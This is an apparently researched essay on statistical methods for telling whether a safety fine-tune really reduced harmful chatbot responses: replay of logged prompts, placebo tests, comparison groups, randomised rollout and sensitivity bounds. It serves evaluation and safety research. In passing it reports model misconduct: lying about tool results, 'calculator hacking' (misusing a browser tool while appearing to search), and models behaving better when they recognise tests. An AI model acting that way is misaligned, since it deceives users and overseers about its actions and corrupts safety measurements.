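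Results from production traffic and test sets later differed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in difficult test conversations, but that undesirable responses did not increase during online testing. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published that February, nor its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contains new production rates. The latter reports a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases, measured on long conversations designed to be difficult.

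## Checking the direction with replay, placebos and randomised rollout

To apply the rule for combining the two errors, an analyst needs the signs of B and E, which can't be determined from a before-and-after comparison. The analyst has to run a second comparison that holds fixed something that varied in the first. The prompts are the easiest thing to hold fixed, by replaying logged prompts through both models.

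### Running both models on the same prompts

The analyst draws a random sample of pre-release prompts, has the old and new models answer each one, and shuffles the answers. People or software then label the answers without being shown which model wrote which. Because both models answer the same prompts, the difference in their harm rates estimates the fixed-prompt effect on the old traffic. Repeating this with post-release prompts estimates the effect on the new traffic.

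The table shows all four harm rates in the running example when the share of hard prompts rises from 4% to 10% and the labels are perfect.

| | Earlier prompts | Later prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.592% (logs) | 1.180% (replay) |
| New model | 0.296% (replay) | 0.590% (logs) |

The difference within a column is the effect of the fine-tune, which is −0.296 points on the earlier prompts and −0.590 on the later ones. The difference within a row is the traffic-shift bias B, which is +0.294 points with the new model and +0.588 with the old.

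Replay can reveal the sign of B even if the classifier reacts to the new model's style. Both rates in a row come from the same model, so if the classifier's error rates depend only on which model wrote the response, the measured difference within the row is J × B. If the classifier also makes more false alarms on hard prompts, the difference includes those too. Within a column, the measured difference is J₀·τ + E, because the classifier can still react to a model's style when the model's name is hidden. An analyst who wants the effect itself therefore still needs human labels on some of the replayed responses.

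Comparing replayed responses with other replayed responses is safer than comparing them with logged ones, because a replay system rarely reproduces a live service exactly. If the system distorts both models' harm rates by the same amount, the distortion cancels out. Replaying the old model on the prompts it originally received also tests the system, since the results should match the logs apart from chance.

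### What replay leaves out

When an analyst replays the fifth message of a logged conversation, the new model continues an exchange that the old model shaped. If the new model had declined to answer the second message, the user might never have sent the fifth. Replaying only opening messages avoids this problem, but it leaves out long conversations, where OpenAI has found its models less reliable.

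Tools cause a similar difficulty, because the web pages and files that a model searches or edits have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the analyst wants to measure. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' replies, using sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services.

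Replay also omits users' reactions, so it cannot estimate the total deployment effect, and it needs many prompts if the harm is rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about one case in 200,000 messages in its experiments.

Models seldom recognise replay as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all conventional safety tests. A model that knows it is being tested may behave unusually well, so conventional tests could exaggerate the benefit of a fine-tune where replay would not.

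### OpenAI's replay study

Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took conversations from the previous model's deployment, removed the last answer, and had the new model write another. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these answers with those in production after the release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments, they tracked 11 categories of disallowed content and nine of misconduct, such as lying about a tool's results. According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

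The paper compares the direction of change in replay and in production for nine of the disallowed-content categories at each of the three model changes. The directions agreed in 20 of the 27 comparisons, and in 12 of the 13 where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, agreed with production in 16 of the 27 and 7 of the 13.

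These results also give a rough idea of how often a shift in traffic reverses the direction of a before-and-after comparison. If replay shows the true direction, large changes in the raw production rate nearly always had the right sign. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, replay and production agreed on the direction in only 8 of 14 cases, barely better than chance. But the same GPT-5 graders labelled both sets of responses. If they judged a new model's style too harshly, replay and production would show the same false rise, so their agreement is evidence about B, not E.

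Estimates can also agree on direction but differ greatly in size. The table gives four of the 27 comparisons, in flagged responses per 100,000. The last column is the change in production minus the change in replay, which would equal J × B if replay were perfect.

| Category and change of model | Production | Replay | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 32.0 → 70.4 | 27.5 → 38.6 | +27.3 |
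| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | −9.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | +1.3 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | +54.1 |

The production figures were about right for violent wrongdoing, but for hate they showed a fall twice as large as in replay. A developer who relied on the hate figures would probably have overestimated the new model's effect.

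Some of these differences come from the replay environment rather than from traffic. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of forecast error for GPT-5.4. They replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with production, which isolates errors caused by the environment. They then compared that replay with one on GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the production rate was 35.2. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the sampling systems used in replay and production, which they have since corrected.

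With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is small enough to be reassuring when forecasting whether a harm will be rare or common, but it could completely hide the effect of a safety fine-tune that halves the harm.

Replay also failed to beat the simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a constant bias in the replay system, which matters most where the true rate hardly changed. Many safety fine-tunes will have small effects on most categories, which is another reason to run both models through the same system.

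### The case of sexual content

Replay predicted the wrong direction for only one large change, the one in sexual content. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, while replay predicted a fall. The rise is too big to be chance, since samples of about 200,000 conversations would contain roughly 106 flagged responses before and 177 after.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 was the safer model and users had started sending more sexual prompts. Another figure in the paper seems to support this. GPT-5.2's replay rate was 100.3 per 100,000 on conversations apparently from its own deployment, against 37.8 on conversations from GPT-5.1's. The model and the replay system were the same in both cases, so differences between the conversations must account for most of the gap.

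But those conversations include the model's own earlier answers. If GPT-5.2 was more willing to begin a sexual story, or went a little further at each turn, the later messages in its conversations would be harder because of the model, even if users made the same initial requests as before. The rise would be part of the total deployment effect, and replay on GPT-5.1's conversations would miss it. Comparing the two deployments on opening messages alone would help separate the explanations. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings while its models were in service, and the grader may raise more false alarms in sexual conversations than in others. So we can't assume that the +54.1 is all traffic-shift bias.

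It also does not measure the effect of safety training, because each of these releases changed the model's abilities as well as its safeguards. A safety fine-tune of an otherwise unchanged model would probably attract fewer new uses and shift the traffic less.

### Replay without access to the logs

Outside researchers can't see a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to five recent OpenAI models and compared the predicted rates with those in production. They found that 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. Errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

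An outsider needs less accuracy to find the direction of an effect than to estimate its size. In a related test by Williams and colleagues, WildChat prompts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower production rate 63.9% of the time, so they are a weak check by themselves. Old prompts will also miss any jailbreak invented since 2024, and the outsider needs access to both models, which is impossible once the developer retires the old one.

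### Placebo comparisons

A placebo comparison looks for a change where the fine-tune can't have caused one. Any difference it finds must be bias or chance.

The simplest placebo test uses a false release date. The analyst takes a long period when the model did not change, picks a date in the middle, and runs the same regression as for the real release. The true effect is zero, so the estimate shows what ordinary changes in traffic and labelling can produce. Repeating this for many false dates gives a range of spurious effects, and a real estimate inside that range is weak evidence that the fine-tune did anything. For the fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo whose refusal rate rose by 17 points, this test would have shown a large spurious effect.

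The false dates in a placebo test should resemble the real release date. If the developer released the fine-tune after a burst of harm, the analyst should choose false dates that also follow bursts, to allow for regression to the mean. Even then, the test can't detect bias from other changes that accompany a real release, such as publicity, new users or a change to the router.

A placebo outcome avoids that last problem because the analyst measures it over the same dates as the real comparison. It should depend on the traffic but not on the fine-tune. For a fine-tune aimed at self-harm, it might be the rate of flagged hate content, or the share of opening messages that a fixed moderation tool scores as risky. If the placebo outcome rises at the release, the traffic has probably become harder.

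Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, show how to use a placebo that is imperfect. In the terms used here,

adjusted effect = measured change − m × (placebo change − fine-tune's effect on the placebo)

where m is the bias in the main comparison divided by the bias in the placebo comparison. Suppose the hard share in the running example rises from 4% to 8%, so that harm appears to fall by only 0.100 points, and a category the fine-tune didn't touch rises by 0.10 points. If the analyst believes that m is between 1 and 3, the adjusted effect is between −0.20 and −0.40. The true effect on the old traffic, −0.296, lies inside that range and corresponds to an m of about 2.

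Nobody knows m exactly, but finding the direction of the bias only requires m to be positive. The correction will be wrong if the fine-tune affected the placebo. If training against self-harm also lowered hate by 0.05 points, the traffic shift must have raised hate by 0.15 points to produce the observed rise of 0.10, so the correction should be larger. If the training lowered hate by more than the traffic shift raised it, the placebo would fall, which would point to the wrong direction for the bias.

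Assuming that the placebo's bias equals the treatment's can give an estimate with the wrong sign. Rohde and Hazlett simulated 5,000 adults for whom exercise lowered the chance of heart disease by 10 percentage points, with vitamin supplements as a placebo treatment. Exercise appeared to raise the chance by 17 points because socioeconomic status was unrecorded. Subtracting the bias found for vitamins reduced the estimate to a 1-point increase, which still had the wrong sign because socioeconomic status distorted the comparison for exercise more than the one for vitamins.

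### A comparison group that kept the old model

Sometimes part of a service, such as one country, one app or the business customers, keeps the old model for a while. The analyst can then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in harm in that group from the change in the group that received the fine-tune.

Suppose the website receives the new model while the app keeps the old one, and the hard share rises from 4% to 10% on both. Harm goes from 0.592% to 0.590% on the website and from 0.592% to 1.180% in the app. The difference between the two changes is −0.002 − 0.588 = −0.590 percentage points, which is exactly the fine-tune's effect on the new traffic. The app shows what the old model would have done with the later prompts, just as replaying those prompts on the old model would.

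This works only if, without the update, harm on the website would have changed by as much as it did in the app, an assumption known as parallel trends. If the app's hard share rises only to 8%, harm there increases by 0.392 points and the estimate is −0.394, which understates the improvement. Rohde and Hazlett show that difference-in-differences is the special case of their formula in which m is 1. Here an m of 1.5 would give the correct answer. An analyst who can't defend exact parallel trends could report results for a range of m.

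Before the release, the analyst can at least check whether harm rose and fell together in the two groups. After the release, users who are refused on the website may switch to the app to get an answer from the old model. This makes the app's traffic harder and the website's easier, and both changes make the fine-tune look better than it is.

A comparison group also removes some classifier error. If the developer adopts a stricter threshold for all responses, the extra false alarms appear in both groups and largely cancel. Errors caused by the new model's style appear only on the website, so the comparison does not remove them.

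### Randomised rollout

Assigning users to the old or new model at random removes the need to assume parallel trends, because the two groups' traffic then differs only by chance unless the models themselves change it. A gradual rollout isn't randomised if paying customers or volunteers get the new model first, and their prompts may differ from everyone else's.

Randomisation does not correct the classifier's errors, and the experiment must be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the halved harm rate in the running example, a developer needs about 7,900 responses per group with perfect labels, or about 38,000 with a classifier that has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. If the original rate were 5.6 per 100,000, the rate measured for self-harm with GPT-5, the developer would need about 840,000 perfectly labelled responses per group. These numbers would be higher if a few users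 sent many risky prompts.

Large services handle that much traffic easily, so the obstacle is usually the developer's reluctance to keep people on a less safe model. A short experiment limits that exposure but gives users little time to adapt. Users in one group can also affect the other, for example by publishing a jailbreak that works on both models.

The pilot group may also differ from the users who receive the model later. In the running example, the fine-tune lowers harm by 5 points on hard prompts and by 0.1 points on easy ones. If only 2% of the pilot group's prompts are hard, even a flawless experiment would give an estimate of −0.198 points, while the effect on the usual traffic is −0.296. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes this kind of error by how much of the variation in the treatment's effect the omitted variable explains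 and how much of the variation in who takes part it explains. If either quantity is zero, the omitted variable causes no error.

A developer that never randomised its rollout can still learn something from the randomness in its models' answers. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording, alongside each answer a user sees, another answer the model could have given and the relative probability of the two answers. Each conversation then becomes a small experiment on some feature of the answer, such as its tone. For refusals, this method could show whether users retry or leave, which replay can't show. It would not show the effect of a fine-tune, because both answers come from the same model.

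### Combining a small experiment with replay and logs

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that combining a small randomised experiment with replay is enough to estimate how well each model would do if everyone used it. In their setting, users choose the model themselves, and a hidden trait may affect both their choice and how they rate the answer. In a before-and-after comparison, the date determines the model, but the problem is much the same because the two sets of scores come from different users and prompts.

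The experiment shows how people score answers when they haven't chosen the model. From it, the analyst learns r(x, m), the average score of an answer m in a context x. Replay supplies the answers that each model would give in each context. Then

value of model a = average over contexts x of [average of r(x, m) over model a's replayed answers m]

This formula does not use the logs. They can make the estimate of r more precise, but the comparison would be valid without them.

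Besides randomisation, the proof requires that replay produces the same distribution of answers as the live model and that the experiment covered similar answers. Scores must mean the same thing in every data source, and the experiment's contexts must represent the traffic of interest. The hidden trait must affect the answer only through the recorded context. This restricts the result to single exchanges, because in a long conversation the user's reactions influence what the model writes next.

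How much the logs help depends on the size of the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 48 news articles, each summarised by 20 models, and measured how much quality a method lost by not recommending the best model for each article. With 2,000 log entries and only 20 randomised scores, using the experiment alone lost 0.0170 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best method that used the logs lost 0.0128. With 200 randomised scores, using the experiment alone was slightly better, losing 0.0121 compared with 0.0128. The researchers created both the logs and the experiment by resampling the same summaries, so real logs might be less helpful.

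A developer evaluating a safety fine-tune may not need a randomised rollout if the policy defines harm by what the response contains, because trained raters can score replayed responses without asking the user. The rollout is necessary when harm depends on the person, for example on whether someone in distress felt worse after reading the answer.

### How strong an unseen shift would have to be

If the old model is gone and there was no comparison group, the sign of B may stay unknown. The analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a traffic shift would have to be to change the conclusion.

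Take the case in which the hard share falls from 4% to 2%, and suppose human labels have removed the classifier's errors. Harm falls from 0.592% to 0.198%, so the later rate is 0.334 times the earlier one. The analyst doesn't know the hard shares but is willing to assume two limits: hard prompts are at most g times as likely to produce harm as easy ones, and were at most r times as common before the release as after it. The shift can then have exaggerated the improvement by a factor of at most

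g·r / (g + r − 1)

With g = 50 and r = 2, the factor is 100/51, or 1.96. The true ratio is at most 0.334 × 1.96 = 0.66, so the fine-tune reduced harm by at least 34%. The real reduction was 50%. The bound is loose because it allows for every earlier prompt having been hard. If the analyst also knows that hard prompts made up no more than 10% of the earlier traffic, the largest possible factor drops to 1.71 and the guaranteed minimum reduction rises to 43%.

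The shift could explain the whole improvement only if hard prompts were at least 3.1 times as common before the release as after it. An analyst who has no estimate of g can set g equal to r and solve for their shared value, which is called the E-value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes it as summarising how strong unmeasured confounding must be to account for a result. The E-value for a ratio R above 1 is R + √(R(R − 1)), and a ratio below 1 is inverted first. Here R is 2.99, so the E-value is 5.4.

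The replay study gives a rough guide to how much bias is plausible. If a change in conversations can alter a rate by a factor of 2.5, as in the worst category for GPT-5.4, the ratio of 0.334 could rise to 0.84, and the fine-tune would still have helped. A change that large could also account for all of a measured fall of less than 60%.

Another summary for linear regressions, the robustness value, is the share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome that an omitted variable would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that later work has extended the underlying approach beyond linear models. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that the usual calculation is too pessimistic when whole groups receive the treatment together, as whole weeks of traffic do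 at a release. A variable that changes only from week to week can't explain why one response was harmful and another in the same week was not, so the analyst should ignore variation within weeks.

The correction can be very large for rare harms. Suppose the running example has ten weeks of logs on each side of the release, the mix of prompts is the same on average, and weekly harm rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 points within each period. The robustness value is then about 2% when calculated from individual responses and about 91% when calculated from weekly rates. In Strezhnev's example, a study of rising seas and support for climate policy across counties, the correction raised it from 7.4% to 12.7%.

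A value of 91% rules out slow drift as the explanation for the whole fall of 0.296 points. A steady decline in difficulty large enough to cause that fall would have given the weekly rates a standard deviation of about 0.085 points within each period, more than the 0.05 in the logs. But the 91% doesn't rule out another change made on the day of the release, such as a new router, because its timing would match the change of model exactly.

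*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2023) shows that an omitted variable doesn't always have to be stronger to reverse a result than to erase it, even though one would expect the estimate to pass through zero on the way. The paper examines Oster's delta, a measure popular in economics that compares how strongly the unobserved and observed variables are related to the treatment. A delta of 1 means that the two relationships are equally strong.

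For a given delta, the true effect solves a cubic equation with up to three solutions. As delta approaches 1, one solution grows without limit, so the implied effect can jump from one side of zero to the other without ever being zero. In one of Masten and Poirier's examples, on social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, reducing the effect to exactly zero would take a delta of magnitude 32, but a magnitude of 0.586 is enough to reverse its sign. They prove that, without further assumptions, a delta of no more than 1 can always reverse the sign. Many economists treat a result as robust if erasing it would take a delta above 1, so a study can pass this test while the sign of its effect remains in doubt.

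Delta also assumes that the observed and unobserved variables are unrelated. Diegert and colleagues offer an alternative that drops this assumption and still compares unobserved variables with observed ones.

The gap between erasing and reversing the effect disappears when the analyst sets a maximum strength for the omitted variable and the effects consistent with that maximum form an unbroken range that widens as the maximum rises. The bound on the running example gives such a range. With g at 50, the highest possible ratio of later to earlier harm rises smoothly with r from 0.334 and reaches 1 when r is about 3.1. Only above that value of r could the fine-tune have increased harm.
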